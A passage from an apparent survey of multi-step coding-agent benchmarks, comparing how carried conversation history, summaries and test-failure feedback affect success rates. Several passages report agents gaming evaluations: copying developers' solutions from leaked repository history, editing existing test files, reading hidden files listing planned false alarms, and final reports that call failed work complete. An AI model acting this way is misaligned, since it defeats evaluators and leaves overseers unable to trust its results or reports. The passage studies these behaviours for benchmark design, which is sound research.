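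The harness sends the whole conversation to the model again at every turn, so long conversations get expensive. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and each request takes 30 turns, the model reads about 1.4 million tokens over three requests in separate conversations, and 4.1 million in a single one. Providers reduce this cost with prefix caching, which reuses earlier processing as long as the beginning of the text hasn't changed. Shortening old material can prevent that reuse. *Context Has a Price* (2026) points out that such edits can change both the bill and the agent's patch.

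There are four common ways to handle a long conversation:

- Keep everything, up to the limit of the context window.
- Summarise, so that a short account replaces the older messages.
- Delegate to sub-agents, which read or edit files in conversations of their own and leave the main one shorter.
- Start afresh, perhaps with notes in the repository for the next session.

### ChainSWE with and without the conversation

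ChainSWE's third condition, SEQ+MEM, is the same as SEQ except that the agent keeps its conversation from one bug to the next. Across seven models and three context settings, agents fixed an average of 36.9% of the bugs with the earlier conversation and 36.5% without it.

Only GPT-5.5 clearly gained from carrying the conversation forward, rising from 42.2% to 46.8%. Its success rate hardly changed on the first bug, where there was nothing to remember, but rose from 28.2% to 37.8% on the third. No other model changed by more than 1.5 points on the third bug. This looks like a real benefit, but an uneven one, since GPT-5.5 gained 7.3 points with summaries and 8.2 with sub-agents but lost 1.6 when the harness kept the full history. Each bug was run only once, so some of that variation is probably chance.

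Five of the seven models scored slightly lower when they kept the full conversation history, one scored the same and one gained a point. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 43.0% to 37.5%, while its cost per chain rose from $1.50 to $3.10.

Jin and colleagues attribute the small average effect to the state of the code, because a longer conversation can't undo existing damage. An agent that remembered its earlier change could still repair it, but nobody tells these agents that a fix has failed, so the conversation may only preserve their belief that it worked. Memory is also unlikely to help where ChainSWE marks a later bug as failed only because it counts an earlier failure again. In BOBA-Bench, restarting the conversation but keeping the broken code didn't help either.

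### Do summaries make chains harder?

Jin and colleagues also compared the three context settings. The first keeps the full history. The second summarises older messages once the conversation exceeds 50,000 tokens, but keeps the latest 50 intact. The third has sub-agents view and edit files, and a typically smaller model writes the edits from the main agent's instructions.

The relative drop from ORACLE to SEQ was 33% with full history, 40% with summaries and 41% with sub-agents. Jin and colleagues conclude that summaries and sub-agents lose information and make agents less robust. The averages below, calculated from their results for each model, only weakly support this conclusion.

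| Context setting | Developers' earlier fixes (ORACLE) | Agent's fixes, fresh conversation (SEQ) | Agent's fixes, old conversation (SEQ+MEM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 61.3% | 40.8% | 39.5% |
| Summaries | 62.4% | 37.6% | 38.6% |
| Sub-agents | 53.2% | 31.2% | 32.7% |

In SEQ the conversation restarts at each bug, so a summary covers only the agent's work on the current bug and can't lose anything about earlier ones. Many SEQ chains probably never triggered a summary, because the longest conversation in a chain averaged about 48,000 tokens with full history. Summaries also did no harm in ORACLE, where the agent works through each bug as it does in SEQ.

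The gap between full history and summaries is 3.2 points in SEQ but 0.9 in SEQ+MEM, where the damage should appear if summaries lost useful information about earlier bugs. The SEQ gap comes mostly from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with summaries. Chance could explain much of the SEQ gap. Summaries could also have led to worse patches that caused trouble at the next bug, but that harm would come through the code, not directly from missing information about earlier bugs.

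The sub-agent result has a simpler explanation. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano lost more than 25 points with sub-agents even in ORACLE, so editing this way already hurt their results on single bugs. The average drop from ORACLE to SEQ was nearly the same in both setups, at 22.0 percentage points with sub-agents and 20.5 with full history.

When the context window is small, trimming the conversation can help a lot. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a window of only 20,480 tokens and 480 seconds for each of 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 43 tasks when the harness supplied the full conversation and 72 when the harness mechanically shortened older tool results. The second version also reacted when the agent repeated itself or stalled, so shortening may not account for the whole gain. ChainSWE's agents had much more room, with carried conversations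 that peaked at about 64,000 tokens on average in windows of at least 200,000.

### Working on the wrong request

SWE-STEPS suggests that an old conversation can seriously harm a coding agent's performance. In its Global setting, where both code and conversation carry over, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 45 of the 80 pull requests in the Mini subset. Shastry and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to sort these failures by cause.

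| Cause of failure | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solving previous issues | 20 | 44.4% |
| Incorrect implementation | 9 | 20.0% |
| Ran out of budget | 6 | 13.3% |
| Failed to find where to edit | 4 | 8.9% |
| Other | 3 | 6.7% |
| Failed to find the relevant file | 2 | 4.4% |
| Failed because of later pull requests | 1 | 2.2% |

Their example of the first cause comes from pandas, a data analysis library. The third request in a chain was to fix an error in `json_normalize`, which turns nested data into a table. The first had been about a different feature, `NamedAgg`. While working on the third, the agent saw test output in which the `NamedAgg` tests passed. It decided that `NamedAgg` must be its current task and rewrote that feature, leaving the error unfixed.

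Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 18 more pull requests in the Global setting than in isolation, so 20 failures of this kind could account for the whole increase. But a single model assigned the labels, and the category is so vague that it could include an agent reasonably trying to repair an old failure the evaluator had just reported. Even in the pandas case, the confusion began with test output about an earlier request, which a fresh agent could also have received. The old conversation probably made the mistake easier, because it contained a full description of the `NamedAgg` task.

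The Aider experiments vary the conversation more directly. Shastry and colleagues added a setting called Local, which clears the conversation after each pull request but apparently leaves the agent's code in place. The agent also received the relevant file paths in all three settings below. The figures give the share of fail-to-pass tests that passed on the Lite subset.

| Model with Aider | Individual (isolated) | Global (conversation kept) | Local (conversation cleared) |
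|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 24.34% | 7.17% | 20.82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.45% | 21.39% | 37.76% |

Clearing the conversation recovered about 80% of the loss for GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the agent's code stayed in place, most of the loss with Aider came from the conversation.

These averages are hard to check because the published table has an error. Its Local figures for the six repositories repeat the PRD figures from another table and can't produce the Local averages. For GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, the table lists a pass-to-pass rate of at least 95% in every repository but an average of 28.18%.

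However, the rows labelled Global, when weighted by the number of tests, match the Local averages to within 0.01 points for both models and both groups of tests. Most likely, the Local results ended up in the Global rows and the averages are correct. The Global averages are also close to the 9.10% and 24.23% that the same models scored in the Global setting without file paths.

### Forty issues in one conversation

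ChainSWE never combines the developers' code with a carried conversation, a setup that would show the effect of memory without any damage from earlier patches. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) tested this setup at Meta in *No Reset*. They gave the agent 420 issues from the 11 repositories in SWE-Bench Pro, up to 40 per repository, in historical order. Before each issue, they restored the developers' code and told the agent about the switch. Only the conversation and the files in the agent's home directory carried over. Each model worked through every sequence three times. The context window held 200,000 tokens, and the conversation was summarized when the window filled up.

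| Model | Issues solved: fresh session | Issues solved: carried session | Solved in all three runs: fresh | Solved in all three runs: carried | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | −46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | 53.6% | 44.5% | 36.9% | −20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.4% | 44.3% | 41.2% | 30.5% | −60% |

With the conversation carried forward, two of the models solved about as many issues as in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 6.1 points lower, with a margin of error of 2.7. All three became less consistent, and the number of issues each model solved in all of its runs fell. This may be because each run builds up a different conversation, so the model starts the same issue with different context each time.

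When they kept the old conversation, the agents also inspected 24% to 32% fewer files per issue and started editing sooner. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seem to have reused earlier information about the codebase without losing accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro cut its effort the most and made broad edits early. It changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in fresh sessions.

Losses were greater with a larger context window, so long raw histories did these models more harm than summaries. With a million-token window, the conversations grew to about 900,000 tokens, and the losses were 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With the smaller window, the harness summarised GPT-5.4's conversation a median of seven times per repository. After a summary, agents did more work on the next two issues, presumably because they had to look things up again,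 but their success rate didn't clearly change.

The issues in this experiment don't have to depend on each other, and the carried-over conversation includes fixes the agent made that are no longer in the code. In a real chain, the conversation could be more useful because those fixes would still be in the code. It could also do more harm if the agent relied on a fix that had failed.

Froger and colleagues also found that training can reduce the loss. Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model, scored 45.8% in fresh sessions but 25.6% in carried ones. They trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Training on one task at a time in fresh sessions left the loss at about 22 points. When each training session started from a conversation of about 100,000 tokens and added six more tasks, the loss fell to 6.0 points.

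The training tasks involved email, calendars and contacts rather than code, so the model had apparently learned something general about working with a long history. Part of the change was that, in sessions with carried-over context, the model spent 2.7 turns per issue on tests, up from about 1.1 before this training.

### Why the results differ

Conversation length probably explains part of the difference between the ChainSWE and SWE-STEPS results. Most ChainSWE chains stop after three bugs, while a SWE-STEPS chain can have 11 pull requests. Aider also lacks OpenHands' method for shortening a long conversation.

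In SWE-STEPS, agents can get test feedback about old tasks while working on new ones. ChainSWE's agents get a new issue and no hidden test results, so it is easier to tell which task is current.

The effect also depends on the model. Shastry and colleagues ran Aider with two inexpensive models from 2025, and ChainSWE used mostly newer ones. In No Reset, three models that performed almost equally in fresh sessions were affected differently by the same kind of history, and the smallest model's performance fell the most. With a capable model and a conversation of moderate length, the average effect is close to zero, but the harm can be large with a weaker model, a very long history or a harness that never trims it.

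### Choosing what to remember

Most of an old conversation is irrelevant to the next request. In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better when they receive only the relevant part. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt existing benchmark tasks and saved the full record of each attempt. They then gave it 99 related tasks, found through references between issues and pull requests. Each of these tasks started in a fresh session from the developers' code.

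| Past experience available to the agent | Related tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 26.3% |
| Full record of the related attempt, chosen by the researchers | 27.3% |
| Summary of the related attempt, chosen by the researchers | 34.3% |
| All full records, with the agent choosing | 26.3% |
| All summaries, with the agent choosing | 22.2% |

The summaries averaged 217 tokens and the full records about 25,600. A summary of the right attempt helped more than the full record, but only when the researchers picked it. When agents chose for themselves, they found the related attempt for only 36% of tasks. Three commercial or open-source memory tools, which search past records automatically, reached between 24.2% and 30.3%.

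The gain from the right summary is just eight tasks out of 99. A larger test on 376 tasks is more convincing because all five agents gained between 1.1 and 5.3 points. But at least 113 of these tasks have the same pull request as their solution as the earlier task did. For those tasks, a summary of the earlier attempt could describe much of the fix, which is more help than an agent would normally get from the previous step in a chain.

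History also helps when the agent is still working on the same problem. In *RevengeBench* (2026), where agents reconstruct a hidden program over several rounds of experiments, all four models did better if they kept their conversation between rounds. GPT-5 closed 71.9% of the initial gap with the earlier conversation and 67.2% without it. In *A-ProS* (2026), which tested repeated attempts at 47 programming contest problems, one pair of models solved four more problems with memory of its earlier attempts than without. In both cases the old messages are about the current task, but when an agent moves on to the next pull request, they often are not.

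EvoMem, a memory method from EvoArena, keeps a history of the agent's notes. When new experience overturns an old note, EvoMem saves both versions along with the reason for the change. Xu and colleagues tested it with eight models on 50 chains of software milestones. The agent started each milestone from the developers' code.

The share of milestones solved rose only slightly, from 27.9% to 28.3%. The average share of a chain completed before the first failure rose from 10.0% to 12.1%. (The paper's text gives slightly different averages from its table.) For three of the models, Xu and colleagues also measured how often a patch broke existing behaviour, and the average rate fell from 9.1% to 6.3%. However, none of these three solved more milestones with EvoMem, and two solved fewer. The notes may have made the agents more careful, or just led them to change less.

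Notes in the repository are a simpler form of memory. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) covers 288 runs of two agents on 17 tasks, with a file of project information supplied in different ways. None of these ways measurably changed how often the code was correct, though the experiment was too small to rule out effects of less than about 10 points. Most failures happened because the agents couldn't write the right code, and a description of the project didn't help with that. The files held general guidance, so the result may not apply to notes an agent writes about its own unfinished work.

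Files that an agent leaves for itself can also mislead it. In one of Froger and colleagues' assistant tasks, an agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Runs with fixed limits like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. The two groups may have had different tasks, so the limits may not explain the whole difference.

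### Reasons to start afresh

Some benchmarks avoid the problem by starting a new session at every step. Lam and colleagues do this in SWE-Chain because a chain of up to 17 upgrades would otherwise require repeated summaries, which might distract the agent, and because developers often return to a project after a long break. They also move earlier specifications and copies of the code out of the agent's reach. Orlanski and colleagues withhold the conversation in SlopCodeBench so that the agent has to work from the code alone. If an earlier design is confusing, the agent can't rely on remembering why it chose that design.

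The argument about long breaks is reasonable for package releases, which can be months apart, but weaker for a series of small pull requests that someone asks for in one afternoon. No Reset offers little support for the concern about summaries, since its agents did better with frequent summaries than with almost the entire history.

Fresh sessions also stop an agent from carrying a way to cheat from one task to the next. In a pilot run for No Reset, Froger and colleagues accidentally left the repository's later history accessible. The agents discovered during the first tasks that they could copy the developers' solutions from it, and by the third task they were solving everything. The flaw never showed up in isolated runs, because each reset erased the discovery.

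## What changes when the agent is told that a test failed

An agent can't learn from its own code or its old conversation that one of its fixes failed a hidden test. The evaluator can use the test result only for scoring or also share it with the agent. Without the result, the agent carries on as though its work were correct. If it is told about the failure, it can attempt a repair before the next step, and its score then also depends on how well it repairs mistakes.

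Feedback can also vary in detail. Suppose the agent's fix to `slugify` handles two spaces but not three. If the agent learns only that something failed, it may rerun its own double-space test, see it pass and find nothing to repair. The name of the failing test, `triple_space`, would reveal the problem, as would error output showing `red--apples` where the test expected `red-apples`.

### Three protocols and why their scores differ

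| Benchmark | What the agent receives after a failure | Chances to repair before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| BOBA-Bench, main test | Nothing | None |
| SWE-Chain | Error output, but only if the code or the tests can't run properly | One |
| SWE-STEPS | Error output from any failed test | Two, after the first attempt |

SWE-Chain gives the agent a repair attempt for problems such as a failed import, which can stop hundreds of tests from running, but not for a function that runs and returns the wrong answer. In SWE-STEPS, Shastry and colleagues score the agent with the same tests that supply the feedback, so it can pass by patching only the cases that appear in the error output. Zeng and colleagues reduce this risk in Multi-step SWE, where many steps come with public checks that the agent can run as it works, but the grader mostly uses other cases.

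Scores from these protocols aren't comparable, even for the same agent. Suppose an agent completes 80% of steps on the first attempt and can repair half of its failures when told about them. Without feedback, its step success rate is 80%, and its chance of completing ten independent steps is 11%. One round of feedback raises these figures to 90% and 35%.

SWE-Chain shows this kind of difference between its results before and after the repair attempt. Claude Opus 4.7's precision rises from 67.4% to 80.6%, and the average over all nine combinations of model and tool rises from 54.0% to 65.4%. The average share of new behaviour delivered rises less, from 39.7% to 44.8%, because the repairs mostly get existing code running again. GPT-5.5 has the highest precision before the repairs, but Claude Opus 4.7 leads by only half a point afterwards.

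### From 4.5 turns to 57

In *StaminaBench*, Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the feedback given to the agent. The agent builds a web server that stores and returns data, then receives up to 100 change requests. Each request combines five changes, such as adding a field or renaming a data type. A program generates the requests and the tests. The run ends when the agent fails a turn and has no retries left.

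The table shows the average number of turns that GLM-5 passed across 20 scenarios using the OpenCode harness. The initial build counts as a turn.

| Feedback after a failure | Retries per turn | Turns passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.5 |
| Only that tests failed | 2 | 10.7 |
| Specific error messages | 2 | 57.0 |

These averages exaggerate the change in reliability, because a small drop in the failure rate makes a run last much longer. If every turn had the same chance of success, the three averages would correspond to success rates of about 82%, 91% and 99% per turn. Bare retries would then halve the failure rate, and error messages would cut it much further.

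Feedback also affects which harness looks best. Without feedback, GLM-5 did better with Mini-SWE, a simpler harness than OpenCode, averaging 6.2 turns. With two retries and specific error messages, it averaged 15.1 turns with Mini-SWE, about a quarter of its average with OpenCode.

The agents' instructions already covered everything the tests required. Many early failures came from overlooking a rule, for example by accepting an empty value in a required field. Detailed feedback probably helped by drawing attention to a requirement the agent had already read. Extra retries helped the stronger models mainly over the first five attempts.

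StaminaBench covers one kind of program and seven open-weight models. When Sobal and colleagues repeated the runs, averages varied by six or seven turns. That variation is too small to explain a rise from 4.5 to 57 turns, but smaller differences between models could be due to chance.

### One message in BOBA-Bench

Cuadron and Gupta tested how much an agent gains from being told only that its work failed. They reran all 280 BOBA-Bench chains with ten models and added a repair round whenever one of the first 19 requests left a test from the chain failing. In this round, the agent saw that request again in a new conversation, with a message that outside verification had failed. The message included no test names or error output. The next request followed whether or not the repair had worked.

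The table compares one attempt per chain with and without the message, so the completion rates differ slightly from the earlier averages over eight attempts. A test counts as repaired if it failed for the first time after one request and passed after the next.

| Model | Chains complete: no message | Chains complete: message | Tests repaired: no message | Tests repaired: message | Chains with a regression: no message | Chains with a regression: message |
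|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 30% | 60% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 69.6% | 26% | 43% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 12% | 39% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 16% | 49% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 22% | 36% | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Average of ten models | 51% | 59% | 18% | 41% | 35% | 41% |

All ten models repaired a larger share of newly failing tests when told that a test had failed (28% to 60%, against 8% to 30% without the message). The effect on completion varied much more across models. GLM-5.3 gained 22 points and rose from seventh place to third, while the three GPT models gained only 1 to 4 points, which could be due to chance.

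The repair rounds also broke working code. The share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the new conversation, in which the agent has to work out again how its earlier code works before it can fix it. The share of chains in which every request was correct at its own step hardly changed, because the evaluator grades each request before the repair.

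A fresh start alone doesn't explain the gain, since restarting the conversation on the broken code without a message didn't help. But Cuadron and Gupta didn't test a neutral prompt asking the agent to check its work again, so some of the gain may come from the extra round of work rather than from being told that something was wrong.

### After a successful repair

Another set of experiments kept one conversation going through each chain. Telling the agent that a test had failed and allowing one repair round lowered the failure rate on the next request by 6 to 11 percentage points for each of the five models tested. This comparison includes unsuccessful repairs, so selecting easy cases can't explain the drop. Requests failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, about as often as after correct work, and 23% to 31% of the time after an unsuccessful repair. Some of that difference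 probably comes from difficulty, since easily repaired faults are more likely to be in easy chains.

The measured benefit depends heavily on the protocol. In the continuous conversations, a repair round after every failure raised GPT-5.6's completion rate by 15 points, compared with 1 point in the main protocol. A chain in the continuous experiment counted as complete only if every request passed before the next one began, so without feedback a single mistake made the whole chain fail. The main protocol scores the final state, so faults that the agent later repairs on its own don't count against it. In the continuous version, the agent also remembered the work it had to repair.

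### Test names, repeated messages and false alarms

Telling the agent which tests failed helps much more than telling it only that a test failed. In the continuous conversations, GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its failed requests after one message without the test names and 46% after one with them. Kimi K3's figures were almost the same. When the message without names was repeated after each failed repair, the models took about three rounds to match one round with names, and after eight rounds they had repaired 54% and 59% of their failed requests.

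Under the main protocol, repeating the message was less effective. Claude Opus 5.5 made 17% of the required repairs after one bare message, 29% after four and 45% after one message with names. These rates are lower than the 60% in the table because they include faults that had survived earlier repair rounds. The agent also broke working behaviour more often in the rounds with names, in 12% of cases compared with 7%, probably because it changed more code.

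A test's name, such as `triple_space`, can reveal part of the requirement as well as the location of the fault. So this experiment doesn't show how well an agent would do if it knew where to look but not what the test checked.

The messages so far always matched the hidden test results. To test the effect of an unreliable checker, Cuadron and Gupta also sent the failure message after a share of correct submissions. The table shows how many of 100 chains were completed, with one continuous conversation per chain.

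| Model | No messages | Accurate messages only | False alarm after 10% of correct submissions | False alarm after 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 44 | 60 | 58 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 64 | 64 | 53 |

The code still worked after about 98% of false alarms, but the rare breakages add up over a chain of 20 requests. At the 50% level, unnecessary repair rounds also took up about a third of all model calls.

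The agents resubmitted their work unchanged after only about 1% of false alarms. In a first version of the experiment, the files listing the planned alarms were accidentally readable, and GPT-5.6 opened at least one of them in 13% to 19% of attempts. It then left its code unchanged after 11% of false alarms. Cuadron and Gupta hid the files and repeated the whole experiment.

False alarms, in which the agent was told that a passing test had failed, did more harm when the agent attempted the repair in a new conversation. Agents broke a passing test after 4% to 11% of false alarms. Accurate messages raised the number of chains Claude Opus 5.5 completed from 69 to 76 out of 100, but it completed only 67 when half of its correct submissions were wrongly reported as failing.

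### Why agents don't find the failures themselves

In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. When those tests passed, the submission still failed the hidden tests for the request 8.3% of the time, barely less than the 8.6% for all submissions. An agent that misreads a request will usually repeat the mistake in its tests. For example, if it thinks the `slugify` bug affects only double spaces, it won't test three spaces in a row.

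In Multi-step SWE, Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen 3.8 Max, while building a mail server, wrote a test with a command's arguments in the wrong order. It then changed its code to match the test, although a specification in its workspace gave the correct order. In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 passed after building an independent test program from available packages and fixing the bugs it exposed. Gemini 4 Argon failed the same task after comparing its work only with one existing program.

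The agents' final reports are a poor substitute for a test result. In a sample of 2,157 reports, agents presented 52% of failed steps as complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26% of failed steps, they listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left. Steps that agents reported as complete without reservations failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more reliable, as only 26% of the steps it reported this way had failed.

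A second model could review the work instead. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models as reviewers on pairs of implementations, one correct and one wrong, written by the same author for the same request. The reviewers judged each implementation separately and could write and run tests. They were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The GPT models also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, but it judged both versions correctly in only 19% of pairs.

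This sample is hard because each wrong implementation had already got past the agent that wrote it. Some may also have met the request as written and failed only because a hidden test was too strict, which no reviewer could have known. The 53% suggests that models rarely catch the mistakes that agents leave in a chain, but a sample this hard doesn't show how well they review ordinary code.

### What benchmarks should disclose

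A reader needs several details about feedback to interpret a chain score:

- What the agent receives after a failure, from nothing at all to full error output.
- Which tests the feedback covers, and whether the same tests decide the score.
- How many repair attempts the agent gets, and whether it still has its earlier conversation.
- Whether the score describes the code before or after the repairs.

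Publishing scores from before the feedback also helps. SWE-Chain does this, but the main results for SWE-STEPS give only the outcome after the last cycle, so a model that is right the first time looks the same as one that needs two rounds of error messages.

Feedback can raise even first-attempt scores late in a chain, because the agent may be building on code that it repaired after earlier feedback. SWE-Chain's scores before and after repair appear to come from the same runs. If so, the scores before repair are probably higher than they would be without feedback. Measuring the full effect of feedback requires a second run of the same chains without it, as in BOBA-Bench.
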